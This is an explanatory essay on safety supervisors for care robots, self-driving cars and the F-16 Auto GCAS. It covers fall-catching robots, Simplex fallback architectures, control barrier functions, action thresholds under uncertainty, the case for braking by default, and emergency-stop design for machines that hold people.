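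Sabbagh Novin and colleagues combine the average score with the average over the worst outcomes. A planner that used only the overall average could overlook an unlikely but dangerous route, while one that used only the worst case might bring the walker every time the patient got out of bed, which would annoy the patient and drain the battery. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the patient will go to a nearby chair, with a fall score of 1, and a 10% chance that they will go to the bathroom, with a score of 8. The overall average is only 1.7, but the average over the worst tenth is 8, so the bathroom strongly affects the decision.

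In simulation, the robot avoided situations with high fall scores. Sabbagh Novin and colleagues had no data from real hospital patients, so they assumed that patients take short routes and stay close to furniture they can hold. A confused patient who gets up at night may not do either.

Robots can also help find out who is likely to fall. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) describes a robot that watches older people stand up, balance and walk. These tests have risks too, because participants with poor balance often needed a support next to them.

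### Harnesses, false alarms and injuries

A harness makes MRBA, the ceiling lift and the FallGown much easier to build, but many older people may refuse to wear one. "Elderly people overwhelmingly do not like to wear harnesses or assistive devices," Roberto Bolli, who designed E-BAR, told MIT News. Ang Wei Tech, who leads the work on MRBA, told Getahun that patients keep asking to use it again. Both may be right, since a patient may accept a harness for an hour of training but not for a whole day at home.

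A person also has to be wearing the harness when they fall. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, 62% of the recorded falls happened in the morning or evening, and 88% happened with nobody else present. Someone who needs help to put on a harness is unlikely to be wearing it when they get up alone to go to the bathroom.

False alarms could easily outnumber real falls. If a user takes 2,000 steps a day and the robot gives one false alarm in 10,000 steps, it will lock up every five days. A person who falls once in 52 days would then experience about ten false alarms for each real fall. Li and colleagues suggest that MRBA should respond to a small stumble with a light correcting force instead of a full stop, which would make false alarms less disruptive and let users practise their own balance. (How certain a robot should be before it acts depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would do.)

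The catch can also hurt the person being caught. Bolli and Asada calculated that E-BAR's airbags press on the skin with about a fiftieth of the pressure that typically causes bruising, and they saw no bruises in their tests, although older people bruise more easily. A device that suddenly holds the hips also leaves the head and chest moving, which could strain a stiff spine. Many falls do little damage. *Impact forces in backward falls* analyses videos of five backward falls in care homes, none of which led to a reported injury. If a robot had broken a rib while catching someone in one of those falls, it would have made the outcome worse.

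A successful catch can leave the user hanging in a harness until help arrives. In *Fall incidents unraveled*, staff took an average of eight minutes to respond to a call, and none of the three residents could get up unaided. The ceiling lift handles this best because it raises the person again by itself.

### Testing with frail people

None of these studies reports a robot catching a frail older person in a real, unplanned fall. Most of the people in the fall and slip tests were healthy young adults, and some tests used weights instead of people. Ethics boards have good reason to be cautious, because a failed catch could break an old person's hip. But young volunteers are poor substitutes, because they can recover from disturbances that would make a patient fall, and when they fall on purpose, they expect it.

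Researchers could instead give the robots to people who are already at risk and record their falls. This is feasible in a care home, since the cameras in *Fall incidents unraveled* captured 26 of the 30 falls. The trial would have to be much larger than the one with 29 patients. If residents fall once in 52 days on average and the robot halves that rate, researchers would need about 28 people with the robot and 28 without it for three months to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that residents use the robot whenever they are awake. If they take it off in the morning and evening, when most of the recorded falls happened, the trial would have to be even larger.

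## Deciding whether to stop or to act

In May 2016, a student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 fighter hard over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. A program called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. This rescue opens *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), an introduction to software that checks a machine's commands while the machine is running.

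An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so the designers of Auto GCAS had to find another response, check that it worked and decide when to start it. Cars and care robots have more options. A car may be able to brake, swerve or pull over, and a care robot may be able to hold, lower or catch someone. Both need a supervisor, a program that compares the available responses and makes sure at least one well-checked response will still work.

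### A main controller and a simpler fallback

Simplex is a common design for such a supervisor. The table shows its parts in the F-16 and in an imagined robot that helps a patient walk.

| Part | F-16 with Auto GCAS | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Main controller, which does the job | The pilot | A learned program that matches the patient's pace |
| Monitor, which predicts danger | Compares the predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain | Compares the predicted stopping place with the top of a staircase |
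| Fallback controller, which is simple and well checked | Rolls the wings level and pulls up | Slows to a halt over 40 cm, then closes the brakes |
| Switching rule | Pull up when the recovery path comes too close to the ground | Brake while the robot can still stop before the stairs |

At each step, the supervisor calculates where the main controller's proposed command would put the machine one step later, then simulates the fallback from there. If the fallback would reach a safe state without breaking a safety limit, the supervisor allows the command. Otherwise, it switches to the fallback immediately. The fallback still works because the supervisor confirmed this one step earlier. PassAvoid, the navigation program described earlier, follows the same logic with braking as its fallback.

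The main controller can therefore be a neural network that nobody fully understands. Engineers have to verify only the simpler parts. *Certified Control* (2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller flies the aircraft while a second controller, based on the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback run correctly in every cycle. They need enough redundancy that a fault in the main computer doesn't disable them too.

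The fallback action also has to help. *Building Safer Robots* (Woodman, Winfield and colleagues, 2012) describes a separate safety layer for home robots that blocks unsafe commands. Blocking commands can keep a robot from driving into someone, but it won't help the robot catch a person who is already falling.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

The supervisor has to switch to the fallback before the machine leaves the recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can still succeed. Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry, and its fallback brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs 40 m to stop. If the supervisor checks every 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m between checks, so the supervisor can let the main controller drive on until the next check only if at least 42 m remain. Otherwise it must brake immediately. If the supervisor waits until the lorry is 30 m away,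 the car hits the lorry at 10 m/s. By then the car is in an inevitable collision state, unless it can steer round the lorry.

On a wet road with half the grip, the same fallback needs 80 m, so a switching rule that assumes a dry road would act far too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the main limit on a safe switching rule as how well the designer knows which situations the fallback can recover from. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that designers have to work out the rule again for each use.

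The supervisor also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it returns control as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may cause the same danger again, and the machine may switch between the two several times a second. Auto GCAS instead holds its maneuver until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground. Other systems wait for a person to reset them.

More complicated fallbacks are also possible. A program that plans a route to the hard shoulder may be too complex to verify, but Hobbs and colleagues point out that a monitor can check each route it proposes. If the planner then fails to find a new route, the car follows the last one that passed the check. A car that has just lost a sensor can therefore follow a route that was checked while the sensor still worked, though this route becomes less reliable with every second because other vehicles keep moving.

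When a machine has several fallbacks, a popular rule is to wait until only one is left and then use it. This avoids needless interventions, but the last option may be a poor one. A car that waits too long may miss its chance to pull onto the shoulder and have to brake in its lane.

### Limiting commands with a barrier function

Simplex switches abruptly from one controller to another. A safety filter can instead adjust the main controller's command just enough to keep the machine safe. Ames, Xu and colleagues developed an influential method for doing this, with cars in mind, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016).

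The designer first defines a safety margin, h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. This is the control barrier function. In its simplest form, the filter allows only commands that satisfy:

ḣ ≥ −γh

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, and γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. If γ is 0.5 per second, a margin of 20 m may shrink at no more than 10 m/s, and a margin of 2 m at no more than 1 m/s. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero.

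For a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, travelling at speed v with maximum braking b, a suitable margin is the distance left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/2b

If the car accelerates at a, the margin changes at a rate of −v(1 + a/b). Putting this into the inequality gives the highest acceleration the filter allows:

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The table applies this to a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s², with γ at 0.5 per second.

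| Distance to the obstacle | Margin h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 30 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 12 m | 2 m | −4.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The filter then picks the allowed command closest to the main controller's. If the controller's command is to hold speed 20 m from the obstacle, the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the controller is already braking at 3 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

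This is gentler on passengers and on drivers behind than full braking at the last moment, but it intervenes earlier. A higher γ delays the intervention, so at 2 per second the car could hold its speed until it was 15 m away. Hobbs and colleagues add that the filter generally needs more computing power than a simple switch.

### When no command is allowed

If a pedestrian steps out 8 m ahead of the same car, the formula requires braking at 5.5 m/s², but the car can brake at only 5 m/s², so the filter has no solution. The filter can also fail when the brakes are strong enough, if two safety limits conflict. Suppose the obstacle is 12 m away and a driver close behind will hit the car if it brakes harder than 4 m/s². The limit for the obstacle requires braking at 4.5 m/s² or more, so no command satisfies both limits.

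*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check in advance for states in which no command is allowed. For machines whose motion and safety limits follow linear equations, it calculates the states in which at least one command is allowed and the conditions under which that stays the case. A car in traffic is harder to analyse because nobody knows exactly what the other drivers will do.

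The designer therefore has to decide beforehand which limit the machine may break. In the conflict with the car behind, braking at 4.5 m/s² risks a light rear-end collision but avoids hitting whatever is ahead. With the pedestrian 8 m away, full braking cuts the impact speed from 10 to about 4.5 m/s. This is the best response available without leaving the lane, although it counts as a failure under the filter's equations. Software that returned an error or repeated its previous command would lose that reduction in speed.

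### How likely harm must be before a machine acts

A self-driving car can often calculate whether it will hit something, but a care robot can't predict as reliably whether its user is about to fall. It may have to act anyway.

Let p be the probability that the person will fall unless the robot acts. Let C be the cost of catching them needlessly, and B the net harm that a needed catch averts. Catching them is better on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

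p × B > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + B)

If a needless catch causes 1 unit of harm and a needed one prevents 50, the robot should act whenever the chance that the catch is needed exceeds 1/51, or about 2%, even if the person will probably be fine.

Doctors have used this reasoning since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in a 1975 paper, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test*. For example, if a treatment's benefit is nine times its harm, doctors should give it when the probability of disease exceeds 10% (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014, *How do physicians decide to treat*).

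The benefit, B, has to be a net figure. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* defines it as the difference in outcome between treating and not treating a patient who has the disease. For a robot, this means subtracting the injuries the catch causes and allowing for failed catches. If the robot catches only half the people it tries to catch, B is much smaller and the threshold for acting is higher.

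With several responses to choose from, the supervisor can compare their expected harm. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Harm if the person would have recovered | Harm if they would have fallen | Expected harm at p = 1% | Expected harm at p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 60 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Steady them lightly | 0.1 | 40 | 0.50 | 2.1 |
| Catch them | 1 | 10 | 1.09 | 1.5 |

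Without the middle option, the robot should catch the person from 2%, because a catch averts 50 units compared with doing nothing. With it, the robot should steady the person from about 0.5% and catch them only from about 2.9%, which lets it act earlier and reserve the catch for clearer cases.

The difficult part is deciding how many frightening, needless catches are worth one prevented hip fracture, and the user may disagree with the manufacturer. In a survey by Djulbegovic and colleagues, 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, were less willing to treat as the benefit fell relative to the harm, but a model that included intuition and regret explained their choices better than the formula alone. A robot will apply whatever numbers its designers give it, so the designers should at least publish those numbers.

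### Why most fall alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when falls are rare. *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* reports 37 falls in about 14.9 million five-second recordings of everyday movement, or about one in 400,000. Suppose a detector catches every fall and wrongly reports a fall in 0.01% of the other recordings. It would give about 1,490 false alarms and 37 real ones, so 2.4% of its alarms would be real.

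The share of alarms that are real is still above the 2% threshold, so the robot should act on every alarm even though nearly all are false. But if the detector caught only 27 of the 37 falls, as the phone system did, only 1.8% of its alarms would be real, so the robot should not attempt a catch.

Some existing detectors meet the threshold and some don't. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* recorded nine care-home residents for 214 hours. The system detected the only fall and gave ten false alarms, so one alarm in 11 was real, but one fall is too few to establish a rate. The best method in *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* detected over 80% of real falls but gave a false alarm every two hours. For someone who falls once in 730 waking hours, only about one alarm in 450 would be real. Detectors that call for help can also wait until the person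 hits the floor, but a robot that has to catch someone must decide before then, with much less evidence.

False alarms can also lead people to switch off machines that annoy them. One pilot told the developers of Auto GCAS that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its requirements therefore rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. If the risk that the user will abandon the robot doubles the harm of a needless catch from 1 to 2 units, the threshold for acting rises to 3.8%, and the robot should ignore alarms that have a 2.4% chance of being real.

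The F-16 team reduced needless automatic pull-ups by delaying them until an alert pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they felt it was time. The team then treated an automatic pull-up as justified only if it began less than 1.5 s before it would be too late. A care robot has less time to wait, because a fall may be over in about a second.

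### The case for stopping by default

The main argument for stopping by default is that a supervisor weighing probabilities can fail in more ways than a brake can.

Stopping is simple because a spring brake closes without a working computer, while evasive action needs working sensors, software and motors. Stopping is also easier to test. An engineer can measure a car's stopping distance on a track, but a supervisory system that chooses between responses must be tested in every important combination of fault and surroundings, which can mean 200 combinations for just ten faults and 20 traffic situations.

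In *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Davnall (2019) argues that when every path leads to a collision, a car should always brake in a straight line. Turning uses grip that the tyres need for braking, so a car that swerves will crash at a higher speed. It may also skid and strike side-on. Davnall cites research in which a driver's risk of death at an impact speed of 30 mph was 3% in a frontal crash and 25% in a crash on the driver's side.

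Davnall also stresses that braking is predictable. Pedestrians know what a braking car will do and can jump clear, whereas a car that swerves onto the pavement may hit someone who has just stepped out of a shop. And braking requires little information about the surroundings. To justify a swerve, the car would need information on how many people are hidden behind those in view, how high the kerb is and whether the verge conceals a ditch.

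This matters most when perception has failed, as it had when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it. Others share Davnall's conclusion. The paper quotes Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, who said in 2016 that the answer is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". It also quotes Rolf, Crook and Steil, who suggest that simple braking may be better than trying to choose whom to kill.

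### Replies to the case for stopping

Davnall's argument covers single-vehicle crashes in which every option ends in a collision. It gives little reason not to change lanes when the next lane is clear, and Davnall acknowledges that other vehicles make the problem more complicated. The argument also concerns the moment before an impact, not the half hour a car may then spend stopped in a motorway lane.

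Brettin and colleagues reply that simply stopping does not necessarily reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In their view, a maneuver that ignores the surroundings shouldn't be called a "minimal risk maneuver", even if it happens to end well. A researcher at the University of Hertfordshire writes in The Conversation that shutting down when a human comes near wouldn't work for a self-driving car that has to move to avoid a collision or a care robot that has to catch someone.

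The Hertfordshire group proposes a principle called empowerment, under which a robot tries to preserve its own and people's ability to affect what happens next. Such a robot would normally avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the way of a falling object. The idea is attractive for situations nobody foresaw. However, the group has tried it mainly in simulations and says the method still has to be made efficient enough to run on any robot. Empowerment would also be much harder to test than a brake.

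In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Amir Sharif (2026) argues for replacing fixed fences with safety zones that software adjusts as people and robots move. As a founder of the robot-safety company 3Laws, Sharif has a commercial interest in this argument, but concedes part of the opposing case by asking for a predictable safety system that still works when AI perception fails.

The concern about perception is the hardest to answer. One approach is to give the monitor a simpler sensing method that is less likely to fail at the same time as the main one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) takes this approach, extending the Simplex design from control to perception. But stopping also relies on perception when a machine has to detect a person first, and a car that stops without sensing its surroundings still depends on the drivers behind noticing it.

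Stopping should remain the default wherever standing still is safe, as it is for most factory arms. Where it isn't, the designer should have to show that the alternative to stopping works with the sensors and motors likely to survive the fault. A car that can't meet this requirement may not be fit for the motorway, because a rule that it should stop doesn't make it safe there.

### A robot that could not choose

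A supervisor also has to choose in time. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes tests of a small wheeled robot that could simulate the consequences of its actions. Another robot, standing in for a person, drove towards a virtual hole in the floor. The first robot could stay safe by standing still or driving round the hole, or it could move into the other's path to make it turn away. It was programmed to choose the action least harmful to the "person", even at the risk of a collision.

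When it had one robot to rescue, it succeeded every time. The researchers then added a second robot to rescue, so that both headed for the hole at about the same time. Winfield (2014) gives the results of 33 runs in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*.

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Rescued both | 3 |
| Rescued one | 16 |
| Rescued neither | 14 |

The robot had time to rescue at least one, but it sometimes started towards one and then turned towards the other. According to Winfield and colleagues, it repeated its simulations every half second, and its controller kept no memory of earlier choices. Small chance differences in starting position and timing often determined the outcome.

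Changing course uses up time. Suppose two people in danger are on opposite sides of a robot that needs 3 s to reach either of them and has 4 s to do so. If it drives towards one for half a second and then turns round, it needs another 3.5 s to reach the other and arrives just in time. If it then drives towards the second person for more than half a second before turning back to the first, it will be too late to reach either.

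Later work made the robot's choices easier to check. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the experiment as a simulation on a grid of 25 squares and examined every possible run. They proved that whenever the robot registered that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, the person did not fall into the hole. They could not prove that nobody ever fell, because the hole was sometimes in the robot's way. The simulated robot could reach any square in one move, so the proof does not show that a slower robot would stop dithering. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes a second version, on humanoid robots, that simulated only a sample of the options. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), a planner generates points where the robot could intercept the person and a separate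 program ranks them, which helps only if the order doesn't change at every update.

One remedy is to make the robot commit to a target, as Auto GCAS holds a maneuver. The robot would switch only if another target became much better or if it could no longer reach the current one.

Lamport (1984) argues in *Buridan's Principle* that no physical device can always make a yes-or-no decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying quantity. For example, a driver at a railway crossing may hesitate when going and waiting seem equally good. A rule to stop when in doubt doesn't solve this, because the driver still has to decide whether there is enough doubt to stop. In practice, computer designers allow a little extra time for the decision, which makes the chance of indecision negligible.

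Lamport also gives a good reason to stop where a machine can do so safely. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can slow down if choosing a side becomes harder, and stop before reaching the tree. The driver may then take a long time to choose, but won't hit the tree. An aircraft in flight can't stop to allow more time for a decision, and neither can a robot whose user is already falling.

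### A stop button on a machine that is holding someone

A person may also overrule the supervisor by pressing the emergency stop. The stop overrides every other function, and the person pressing it doesn't have to consider the effects, so the designer has to ensure that it doesn't make the robot drop someone.

A robot that holds people should have an emergency stop that is safe for the person being held. The button halts all powered movement, and spring-closed brakes or a locking screw support the person without the computer. If someone presses the button while the robot is catching a falling person, the brakes should finish slowing the fall instead of letting go. This design is better than letting software delay the stop until the person is safe, because faulty software could ignore the button, perhaps while the robot is crushing someone's arm.

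Holding still is not enough if a limb is trapped or the person needs to get down, so the machine needs separate controls.

| Control | Effect | Who should be able to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts movement and holds the person | Anyone nearby, including the user |
| Lower | Brings the person down slowly | The user, or a helper who can see what is underneath |
| Release | Opens the grip or frees a limb | A helper at the machine, once something else supports the person |
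| Full power-off | Disconnects everything | A technician, with nobody in the machine |

These permissions should differ because of the action threshold. It makes sense to let a visitor or a confused patient press the stop button, since a needless stop leaves someone waiting for a few minutes. Fewer people should control the release, because using it needlessly can break a hip. A remote operator could reasonably have the stop control but not the release, because a camera may not show whether a chair has rolled away.

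Pilots can start an Auto GCAS recovery themselves, and a care robot could likewise have a button that users can press to be held when they feel faint. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped pilots trust the system. Users of a care robot should be able to decline automatic catching before a walk. If the robot is switched off while it is carrying their weight, it should put them down first.

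A two-legged robot is the hardest case because its stop button would have to start a powered crouch, which depends on the parts that may have failed. Until designers can solve this problem reliably, a robot that lifts people should have a wheeled base.
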